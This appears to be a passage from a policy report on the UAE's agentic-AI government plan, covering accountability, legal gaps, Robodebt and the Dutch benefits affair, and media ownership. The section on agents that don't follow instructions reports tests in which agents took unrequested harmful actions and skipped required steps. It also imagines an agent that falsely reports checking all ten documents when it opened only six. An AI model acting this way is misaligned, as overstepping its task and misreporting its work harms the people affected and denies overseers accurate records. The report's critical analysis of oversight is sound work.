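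So far the government has assigned responsibility only to organisations. According to The Week, its governance framework defines the roles of ministries and other federal entities. The immigration authority would therefore probably be responsible for the refusal, but officials don't appear to have published a rule for when one entity's agent relies on another's mistake.

### "Human leads, AI enables"

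The best-known official principle on human control is "human leads, AI enables". It comes from the workshop on 9 August 2026 that opened the plan's third track, on strategy and policy, as reported in the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Officials there also outlined "task classification frameworks", or ways of sorting government tasks.

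Neither ANI nor Middle East AI News reports the categories in the classification. It could be very useful if it separated the tasks an agent may finish alone from those that need a person. Officials may instead have sorted tasks by subject or urgency, which would not indicate whether an agent or a person makes the decision.

The principle applies to the plan's strategic track, the part of government that needs it least, because a minister will almost certainly approve a new energy policy in person whatever the rules on AI. Tax audits and permit renewals belong to the other two tracks, and in a September article Middle East AI News again linked the principle only to the strategic track.

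Other officials have made broader promises. In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said that AI could inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She was describing an AI system for drafting laws, three months before Sheikh Mohammed announced a plan for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Week reports that officials will keep their judgment over "consequential matters", but it cites no rule and doesn't define the phrase. Without a definition, an authority that handles thousands of permits may treat a refusal as routine even though it could force the applicant to leave the country.

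As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published list, covering the whole federal government, of the decisions that must involve a person. The most likely place for one is a practical guide to designing services with agentic AI, which the project's national committee issued only in Arabic. In its summary of the guide, the UAE Government says that AI assistants should carry out "authorised actions" and that entities should provide human support when needed. Human support is weaker than human review, because an employee can support an applicant by explaining a refusal even if nobody has the power to change it.

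Existing laws require an employee to conduct a tax audit and to approve a federal purchase, but those rules don't protect someone applying for a permit or a pension.

The UAE's central bank has gone further in its guidance for the financial companies it licenses. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the guidance distinguishes AI systems that a person monitors from those that run without direct human involvement, which companies should use only for "low-risk, non-material processes" with suitable controls. Customers can ask for a human review, challenge an AI-driven decision and correct inaccurate data. A resident may therefore find it easier to challenge an AI decision by a bank than one by a ministry.

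The government could adapt that approach by letting agents approve applications but not refuse them. In the permit example, the agent would send the case to an employee, who could phone the employer. This wouldn't suit every service, because some wrong approvals, such as giving a passport to an impostor, would do more harm than keeping an honest citizen waiting.

### What data protection law covers

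The UAE's Personal Data Protection Law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, includes some of the rights that a person in this position would need, but it doesn't apply to the government. It lets people ask which decisions an organisation has made about them by automated processing. They can object to an automated decision that has legal consequences or seriously affects them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and other laws. If they ask, the organisation must involve a person in reviewing the decision.

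Article 2 of the law excludes government data, government authorities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. A ministry that used an agent to refuse a permit would therefore have no duty under this law to disclose the automation or review the case. A company that ran the agent for the ministry would probably be exempt for the same records because they would still be government data, although the text leaves some room for argument.

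Even private companies face little enforcement. The law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (15 June 2026) notes that the government still hadn't issued the regulations needed to implement the law. The Data Office, the government's data protection regulator, never became fully operational.

On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed announced a new authority that would absorb the Data Office, the government's AI office and the digital government section of the telecoms regulator. It reports to the Cabinet, and its tasks include setting AI standards and making federal entities comply with them. According to Morgan Lewis, the market expects it to finish the missing regulations for the 2021 law. Those could make the law work better, but regulations can't normally remove an exemption in the law itself.

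The authority may also find it hard to be a strict supervisor. Its functions include supporting a "unified digital government system using Agentic AI", according to Dubai Media Office. Its chairman, Al Olama, also leads the plan's work on AI technologies and data. If an agent made serious mistakes, he would have to weigh stopping it against a target he is helping to meet.

Tax law has its own confidentiality rules, and the UAE's cybercrime law punishes unauthorised access to government data. These laws deal with people who see or leak information they shouldn't, but they don't help someone whose information an authorised agent has misread.

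### Notice, reasons and human review

Federal entities appear to have no general duty to tell people that AI took part in a decision. The Cabinet adopted a code for government services on 23 April, the day Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan. The official account in Dubai Media Office mentions quality, simpler procedures and customer experience, but not disclosure of AI. The UAE also has an AI charter with 12 principles, which include safety, algorithmic bias and "human commitment", according to the consultancy KPMG. The charter can guide the people who design a service, but an applicant can't use it to make a ministry reopen a case.

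People who are not told that an agent handled their case may not know what kind of mistake to look for. An applicant who believes an employee read the file will probably assume that the authority has the right employer on record, while one who knows that an agent assembled the file from three databases has a reason to ask what each one contained.

The right to an explanation depends on the type of decision. The FTA must explain its answer to a reconsideration request, and a company that loses a tender can ask why. The UAE doesn't appear to have a general law requiring every federal body to explain its decisions or have a person review them.

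People can still go to court. The constitution gives everyone the right to complain to the authorities, including the courts, about violations of their rights, and gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between individuals and the federation. A judge can examine a decision whether a person or software made it. But a lawsuit is too slow and expensive to be a good way to correct an error such as a wrong employer name, and an applicant without a valid permit may not be able to wait for the result.

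### Robodebt

Two foreign scandals, neither involving AI agents, show what can happen when automated decisions go wrong and the usual remedies fail. Australia's Robodebt used a fixed formula, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a system that gave applications a risk score.

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that reclaimed welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. Software compared the income people reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

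Averaging annual income across fortnights gave wrong results for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Dividing the student's annual income of A$13,000 by 26 fortnights gives A$500. The system would treat the student as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero. A person who had reported everything correctly could therefore end up owing money.

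The Australian government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment. That is an average of about A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million before it stopped. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

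In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way didn't fit the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet the next year left out this advice. Frontline staff later warned their managers that the debts were wrong, but the department had designed the scheme to run with much less manual checking. The first letters didn't include the compliance team's telephone number.

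Appeals helped some individuals but didn't protect other people. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that an average didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed against those rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem had no easy way to learn about them. The commission also found that officials had misled the national ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

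The commission made 57 recommendations. It wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, and departments' websites would explain in plain language when and how they use automation. The commission said departments should make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

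### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and employees checked those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration had unlawfully used nationality in this scoring, which made applicants without Dutch citizenship more likely to be checked.

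Officials caused much of the harm by investigating whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency and treating small mistakes as a reason to reclaim everything. The score didn't take anyone's money away by itself. For example, a parent who had received €12,000 for a year but couldn't prove a payment of €500 towards the childcare might have to repay all of it. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes.

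Employees reviewed the flagged applications, but this didn't protect the parents. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no explanation when the model gave an application a high score. An employee who sees only that a file is risky may keep searching until they find a problem, and under the strict rules a missing signature could count as one.

Sandra Palmen, one of the administration's own legal advisers, also warned it in March 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families that August. The administration didn't act on either finding at the time. Parents who went to court often received incomplete files, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

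A parliamentary committee published the first major inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the courts, and called on each to work out how to prevent a repetition and put things right for the parents. The government resigned a month later. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), recommended stronger legal protection for citizens.

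### What would carry over to AI agents

A modern agent might have avoided Robodebt's central mistake. It could have read the student's payslips, found that they stopped in December and raised no debt for the later fortnights. But that would have helped only if officials had wanted it to use the payslips. The formula worked as they had designed it, and a better model wouldn't have changed the legal advice or made anyone follow it.

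Several of the human causes could recur in the UAE. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt, so stopping it meant admitting that the money wouldn't arrive. UAE ministers are under pressure to meet the 50 per cent target, and the government judges them partly on speed. In both scandals, people had to disprove the state's claim with their own records. UAE taxpayers already have to do this in most disputes, and must pay the tax before anyone outside the FTA hears their objection.

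Scale would carry over too, because an agent that misunderstood a tax rule could misapply it to every similar return in the country.

The Dutch case is a warning for anyone who relies on "human leads". Employees were formally in charge of the flagged applications, but they couldn't correct the model's errors because they didn't know why it had flagged them. The rules also encouraged harsh decisions. In experiments, trained professionals have also followed wrong AI advice.

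Agents add problems that the older systems didn't have. Anyone with the Robodebt formula and a person's income could repeat the calculation and find the mistake. An agent may treat two identical cases differently, and its written explanation may not match what led it to the answer. It may also do things that nobody asked for. To investigate a complaint, an authority would need a log of what the agent did, including the model version it used.

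### Agents that don't follow instructions

In tests, AI agents have taken harmful steps that nobody requested and skipped steps that the rules required. In Atomicwork's simulated company, some agents made changes without checking what depended on them, and shut down something in use. In Yu and colleagues' customer service tasks, agents often reached the right outcome without following the required process. Neither test involved the UAE's agents, and officials haven't named the models their agents use. Different models do well on different tasks, so the government would need to test the exact model an entity uses, and test again whenever the supplier replaces it.

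A government agent that skips steps could appear to perform well. Suppose it must check ten documents before closing a case. If it opens only six but reports that it checked all ten, the case closes sooner and the entity's average time improves. A manager who reads only the final report would see nothing wrong, but a log of the files the agent opened would show that it skipped four.

The government may have such a check in mind. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site, reports that an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee federal agents, and that AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously. Al Olama had mentioned a control tower in October. The official summary of the strategy in Gulf News doesn't mention it, and officials don't appear to have said what it records, who the reviewers are or whether they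 can switch an agent off.

A supplier may also discover a fault before the government does. Until the supplier reports it, ministries can't check past cases or warn the people affected. The announcement of FedAI's 17 partners doesn't mention a deadline for reporting incidents to the government. Their contracts may contain one, but the government hasn't published them.

### Which safeguards exist

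The strategy approved in November has targets for speed, security and accuracy, but the Gulf News summary of it mentions no targets for answering complaints or correcting mistakes. The table lists safeguards against the failures above and what is publicly known about each in the UAE.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Public evidence in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| A list of decisions that need a person | Entities automate harmful decisions without debate | No general list; employees must conduct tax audits and approve purchases |
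| Notice that an agent took part | People don't know what to check | No general duty on federal entities |
| Reasons and a human review on request | People can't find or correct a mistake | Reasons in some procedures, including tax reconsideration; no general right to human review |
| No payment until an outside body has ruled | People pay for the state's mistake | Not for tax objections |
| A full log of each agent's actions | An agent hides or misreports what it did | Officials have mentioned a control tower, but not what it records |
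| Independent audits with published results | Officials ignore internal warnings | No published audit of the four May agents |
| A deadline for reporting incidents | Victims and other entities learn too late | No published deadline for AI agents |
| A duty to reopen similar cases | One person wins an appeal and the rest get nothing | No published rule |

Some of these may exist in internal documents. For instance, an entity could keep excellent logs or require an employee to approve every refusal. But applicants can't invoke a rule they don't know about, and outsiders can't tell whether the entity follows it.

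Zero-trust security could stop an agent from opening files it doesn't need, and training could help employees notice a bad draft. Neither would give the permit applicant a way to challenge the decision.

The duty to reopen similar cases would have made a great difference in both scandals. Suppose an agent misreads a rule and wrongly refuses 10,000 applications, and one applicant in 20 appeals. Even if all 500 appeals succeed, 9,500 people still have the wrong decision. After the first successful appeal, an authority with a good log could find every case in which the agent applied that rule and correct the wrong decisions without waiting for more complaints.

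## How media and analysts responded

UAE news outlets covered the launch of the four agents favourably and added little to the official text. The sharpest criticism came from abroad and was mostly published before the launch, so it concerned the April plan.

### Coverage of the launch

Gulf Today (2026) reprinted Sheikh Mohammed's statement almost word for word. The radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 published a shorter version of the official account on its website, titled *National retreat showcases UAE Government's Agentic AI project*. The National (2026) paraphrased the four official descriptions one after another. The launch reports by Fast Company Middle East, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Emirates247 quote nobody outside the government.

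Media paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. Dubai Media Office said the audience of 400 at the retreat included "media officials". Fast Company Middle East wrote that more than 400 officials "have been tasked with overseeing the strategy", a much more formal role than attending.

How independent the agents seemed often depended on the verb in the headline. The National's headline said the agents "aid" tax audits, while Fast Company Middle East's said they "automate" public services. Khaleej Times made the strongest claim, that four agents "run" public services, and its headline is preserved in GCC AI Research's *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services*. The official descriptions support "aid" for most of the agents, but not "run".

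The fullest independent reporting came nine days after the launch, when The National (2026) interviewed academics, consultants and technology suppliers. Most discussed where agentic AI was heading. The article mentions the federal agents in one sentence, reporting that officials had "unleashed" them to "manage" tax auditing, technical support and procurement. Officials don't appear to have published anything in those nine days that justifies the stronger verbs.

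In the article, Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. That would be 730 million a year, more than twice the 308 million digital transactions that federal entities completed in 2025. Presight also works for Abu Dhabi's own government, which may explain some of the difference. The article also doesn't define a "decision", and the count might include every step in choosing an ambulance's route.

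### Who owns the outlets

Federal and emirate governments, or members of the ruling families, control many of the outlets that reported on the plan. The table draws on State Media Monitor's *UAE* and its profiles *International Media Investments (IMI)*, *Abu Dhabi Media Network (ADMN)* and *Dubai Media Incorporated (DMI)*.

| Outlet | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| WAM | The federal government |
| The National, Sky News Arabia | IMI, which belongs to Sheikh Mansour's investment vehicle |
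| Aletihad | The Abu Dhabi government |
| Al Bayan, Emarat Al Youm, Emirates247 | The Dubai government |

Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the agentic AI plan, also owns The National, which reported on it, through IMI. Abu Dhabi Media owned the newspaper from its launch in 2008 until IMI bought it, The National reported. IMI gained full control of Sky News Arabia in 2026, when the British broadcaster Sky left their joint venture.

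WAM has been part of the National Media Authority, a federal body, since January 2026. The authority also licenses and monitors the media, so an editor who reprints WAM's text is using the regulator's words. State Media Monitor's list of seven main organisations doesn't include the publishers of Gulf News or Khaleej Times.

Press-freedom groups rate the UAE very poorly. Reporters Without Borders ranked it 158th of 180 countries in 2026, up six places but still in the worst category, "very serious". Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives it 18 out of 100 overall, with 0 out of 4 for independent media and 0 out of 4 for government openness.

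Critics also face personal risks. In 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates*. Freedom House reports long prison sentences for online content and arrests of ordinary internet users for peaceful activity. Even without such pressure, UAE outlets have long adapted their editorial policies to support government development, according to *United Arab Emirates*, Darwish and Almansoori's study of journalism there.

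These outlets are still useful for learning what officials announced and when. They are less likely to investigate an agent that failed, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that the four agents work well. It's also hard to tell whether local experts support the plan as strongly as their published comments suggest.

### The case for moving quickly

Few supporters discussed the four agents. The National's editorial *The UAE is on a journey* (2026) went online early on launch day and discussed the training programme and the 50 per cent target. Four days later, Ibrahim's Aletihad article *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (2026) quoted several experts but did not mention the agents.

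The editorial argues that the UAE has the infrastructure and experience to adopt agentic AI across the whole government instead of in one or two departments. It describes the two-year timetable as ambitious, but also as a chance to find out "what works and what doesn't". That is a good argument for a trial, but the public can learn from the trial only if the government publishes the failures too.

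Most supporters first point to faster services. Amr Kamel, who runs Microsoft UAE, told The National that software could spot missing documents before someone submits a permit application. Hetarth Patel of WebEngage, a marketing software company, said starting a business could automatically trigger the licence, visa and compliance steps. Both examples would save people time even if an employee still made every decision.

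Jad Haddad of the consultancy Oliver Wyman sees a wider economic gain because delays are a hidden cost for companies. If a new restaurant pays AED 30,000 a month in rent while it waits for a licence, cutting the wait from three months to one saves it AED 60,000. An agent could shorten the wait this much if paperwork caused the delay, but not if the restaurant was waiting for a health inspector. None of the experts in Ibrahim's article estimated the gain for the whole economy.

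The third argument is that the UAE can act faster than other countries. Lisa Lyons of Mercer, a workforce consultancy, said the UAE could align policy, staff and services more quickly than many larger governments. Abhay Pandey of MAST Consulting Group contrasted the country's "execution-led approach" with markets still debating policies and risks.

A government with this much central authority could also stop a bad agent quickly, but its leaders would have to hear about the problem first. In many countries, newspapers and opposition politicians would help expose it, but the UAE bans political parties and its press has little freedom.

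### "The Agentic State"

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for this kind of government. The paper comes from a Berlin centre that the World Economic Forum co-founded. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia who spoke at the May retreat. A later edition has more than 20 other contributors, according to ComplexDiscovery.

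Ilves and colleagues argue that earlier reforms moved forms online but didn't change how government was organised. Some countries then grouped services around events such as the birth of a child. Estonia spent millions of euros on this, but it still failed people with unusual needs, such as a single mother without citizenship who gives birth away from home and has no secure housing. An agent could put together the right services for her at almost no extra cost.

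Government AI agents would decide routine cases according to performance targets and pass only the unusual ones to staff. This assumes that an agent can recognise an unusual case. If it mistakes an unusual application for a routine one, no employee will see it.

The paper also calls for services to be "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic". Personalising the language and timing of a letter is attractive, but people in the same position should get the same benefit. An agent that adapts the decision as well as the explanation could treat them unequally.

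Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that they are fairly optimistic about the technology's reliability and don't cover AI safety, ethics or regulation in depth. They also expect many current attempts to transform organisations with AI to fail. The paper is therefore much more useful for understanding why a government might want agents than for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use.

### Who stands to gain

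Many of the people quoted work for companies that could profit from the plan. In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, for example, the Gulf News reporter Al Hammadi (2026) quotes two Deloitte partners on the benefits of agents and notes that Deloitte was presenting its own agent products at an Abu Dhabi government event.

| Company | Who commented | Its possible interest |
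|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Amr Kamel | Partner in FedAI and the training programme |
| Presight | Thomas Pramotedham | Partner in FedAI and the training programme |
| Deloitte | Mike Horseman, Shargil Ahmad | Agent products for Abu Dhabi's government |
| Oliver Wyman | Jad Haddad | Consulting on AI |
| Mercer | Lisa Lyons | Consulting on jobs and skills |
| MAST Consulting Group | Abhay Pandey | Consulting work that grows with government adoption |
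| Konexo | Aben Pagar | Advice on digital risk |

Pandey acknowledged the business opportunity, saying that government adoption would increase demand for compliance tools, cybersecurity and AI governance. Experts who urge caution can also have a commercial interest. For example, in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Pagar recommends the kind of controls that a risk consultancy helps organisations set up.

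### Objections and replies

**Errors and accountability.** Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, called the plan "reckless". Their article, which Taipei Times (2026) republished from Project Syndicate, appeared 13 days before the launch. They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps is hard to trace, and that people then have to prove their innocence.

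They cite Robodebt, the Dutch benefits affair, and cases in Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people received. Some people with cerebral palsy or multiple sclerosis lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care. Courts eventually stopped the systems. People in the UAE might not have the same protection, since Freedom House gives the country zero out of four for judicial independence.

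Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also imagine a single mother whose childcare benefits are frozen by an agent that flagged her bank activity, and whose appeal goes from one automated system to another. *The Agentic State* describes a mother who benefits from an agent because it helps her find services. Both stories are plausible, so the case for an agent depends heavily on whether it has the power to find services for people or to stop their payments.

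The best reply is that the government may not intend to use agents this way. The descriptions of the four May agents are mostly about helping staff, and The Week reports that human officials will remain responsible as agents carry out more of the work. But Ramos and Stojmenova Duh were responding to Sheikh Mohammed's own words about AI that acts without human intervention.

Pagar's proposals are more practical. He wants every AI system to have a named owner responsible for its performance and risks, and he wants people to be able to challenge decisions that AI has influenced. He said Gulf governments had often set out good principles but were still working out how to apply them day to day.

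**Feasibility.** The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), published the day after the UAE's announcement, warns that governments in general risk investing in the wrong places and launching pilots that never grow. Supporters reply that the UAE already has the digital identity system and connected services that an agent needs before it can act. These make the deadline more realistic for simple services, but they don't show that agents can handle half of the government's work.

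Ranjan, an analyst at the research company IDC, told Computer Weekly that bias was a particular concern in a population with many languages and cultures. He recommended ongoing audits because testing before launch isn't enough. On the other hand, an agent that speaks fairly good Malayalam may help a resident more than a clerk who speaks none.

Few critics seem to have examined how the plan could affect surveillance. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns of errors, bias and weak oversight in a country without democratic checks, but mentions mass surveillance only in connection with the United States. The concern also applies to the UAE, where an official who wants to build a profile of someone may now have to request records from five entities. An agent with access to all five could compile the profile in seconds.

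The government can reply that it already holds these records, that it has promised in its data policy to protect privacy, and that zero-trust checks could limit what each agent sees. But government data is exempt from the Personal Data Protection Law, so residents have to rely mainly on the government's own restraint.

Lyons said the government needed to build its own skills to avoid relying solely on outside technology companies. Al Olama, the AI minister, has also warned against the concentration of technological power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. Computer Weekly links the regional war to UAE outages at AWS, one of FedAI's foreign partners. The open models on FedAI reduce dependence on suppliers, but they wouldn't help if the data centre failed.

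Commentators on both sides paid little attention to the changing definition of the 50 per cent target. Rights groups don't appear to have published detailed assessments of the four agents. The 2026 reports by Human Rights Watch and Freedom House mainly cover 2025, before the plan existed.

*UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (OECD, 2026) lists the plan as an AI "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, but reports none so far. The entry was generated by AI for a database of news stories and doesn't represent the OECD's view.

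### Whether the UAE is first

On 23 April Dubai Media Office called the plan a "world first". By 18 May the wording was more careful. Dubai Media Office reported that Sheikh Mohammed spoke of a strategy "to make the UAE the first government in the world" to use agentic AI across half of its services and operations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* similarly says that the UAE would be first if it meets the deadline.

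The UAE seems to be the first national government to set a target of this size, but three other programmes used AI agents or similar assistants before it did.

| Country | What it had done | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Connected assistants across more than 18 government organisations | The public |
| Ukraine | Opened Diia.AI, an assistant that can issue an income certificate, in September 2025 | The public |
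| Singapore | Built pilots in which several agents work together | Mainly government staff |

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to a broad claim that the UAE was first. Its Diia.AI assistant could complete a government service, issuing an income certificate on request, about 18 months before Mira is due to open. But one certificate is a tiny part of a government's work, and Ukraine doesn't appear to have set a target like the UAE's.

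*The Agentic State*, a page by the British consultancy Elsewhen, describes a Singapore pilot in which agents worked like a team of data scientists, dividing up the analysis of customer records and calling in specialist agents. The page gives no figure for how widely Singapore uses such systems, and they may have spread since. Albania's AI "minister" is even harder to compare, because the title doesn't show how much work the software does.

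The UAE government's 2025 claim that it would be the first to use AI to help write its laws had similar problems. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) points out that the US state of Ohio had begun using AI to revise its administrative law in 2020, and that France had trained its own model for legislative work. The UAE's plan may have been more ambitious, but it was part of an existing trend.

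"Scale" can also mean the share of a government's work that agents do, or the total amount. Suppose agents do half the work of a government with 80,000 employees and 5 per cent of the work of one with two million. The first has automated a much larger share, but the second has automated the work of 100,000 people, compared with 40,000. The UAE's claim is strongest if "scale" means share.

The UAE has until April 2028 to deliver on its plan. As of early December 2026, it had not published how many services it had converted, so there was no way to tell whether agents did a larger share of government work there than in Estonia, Singapore or Ukraine.
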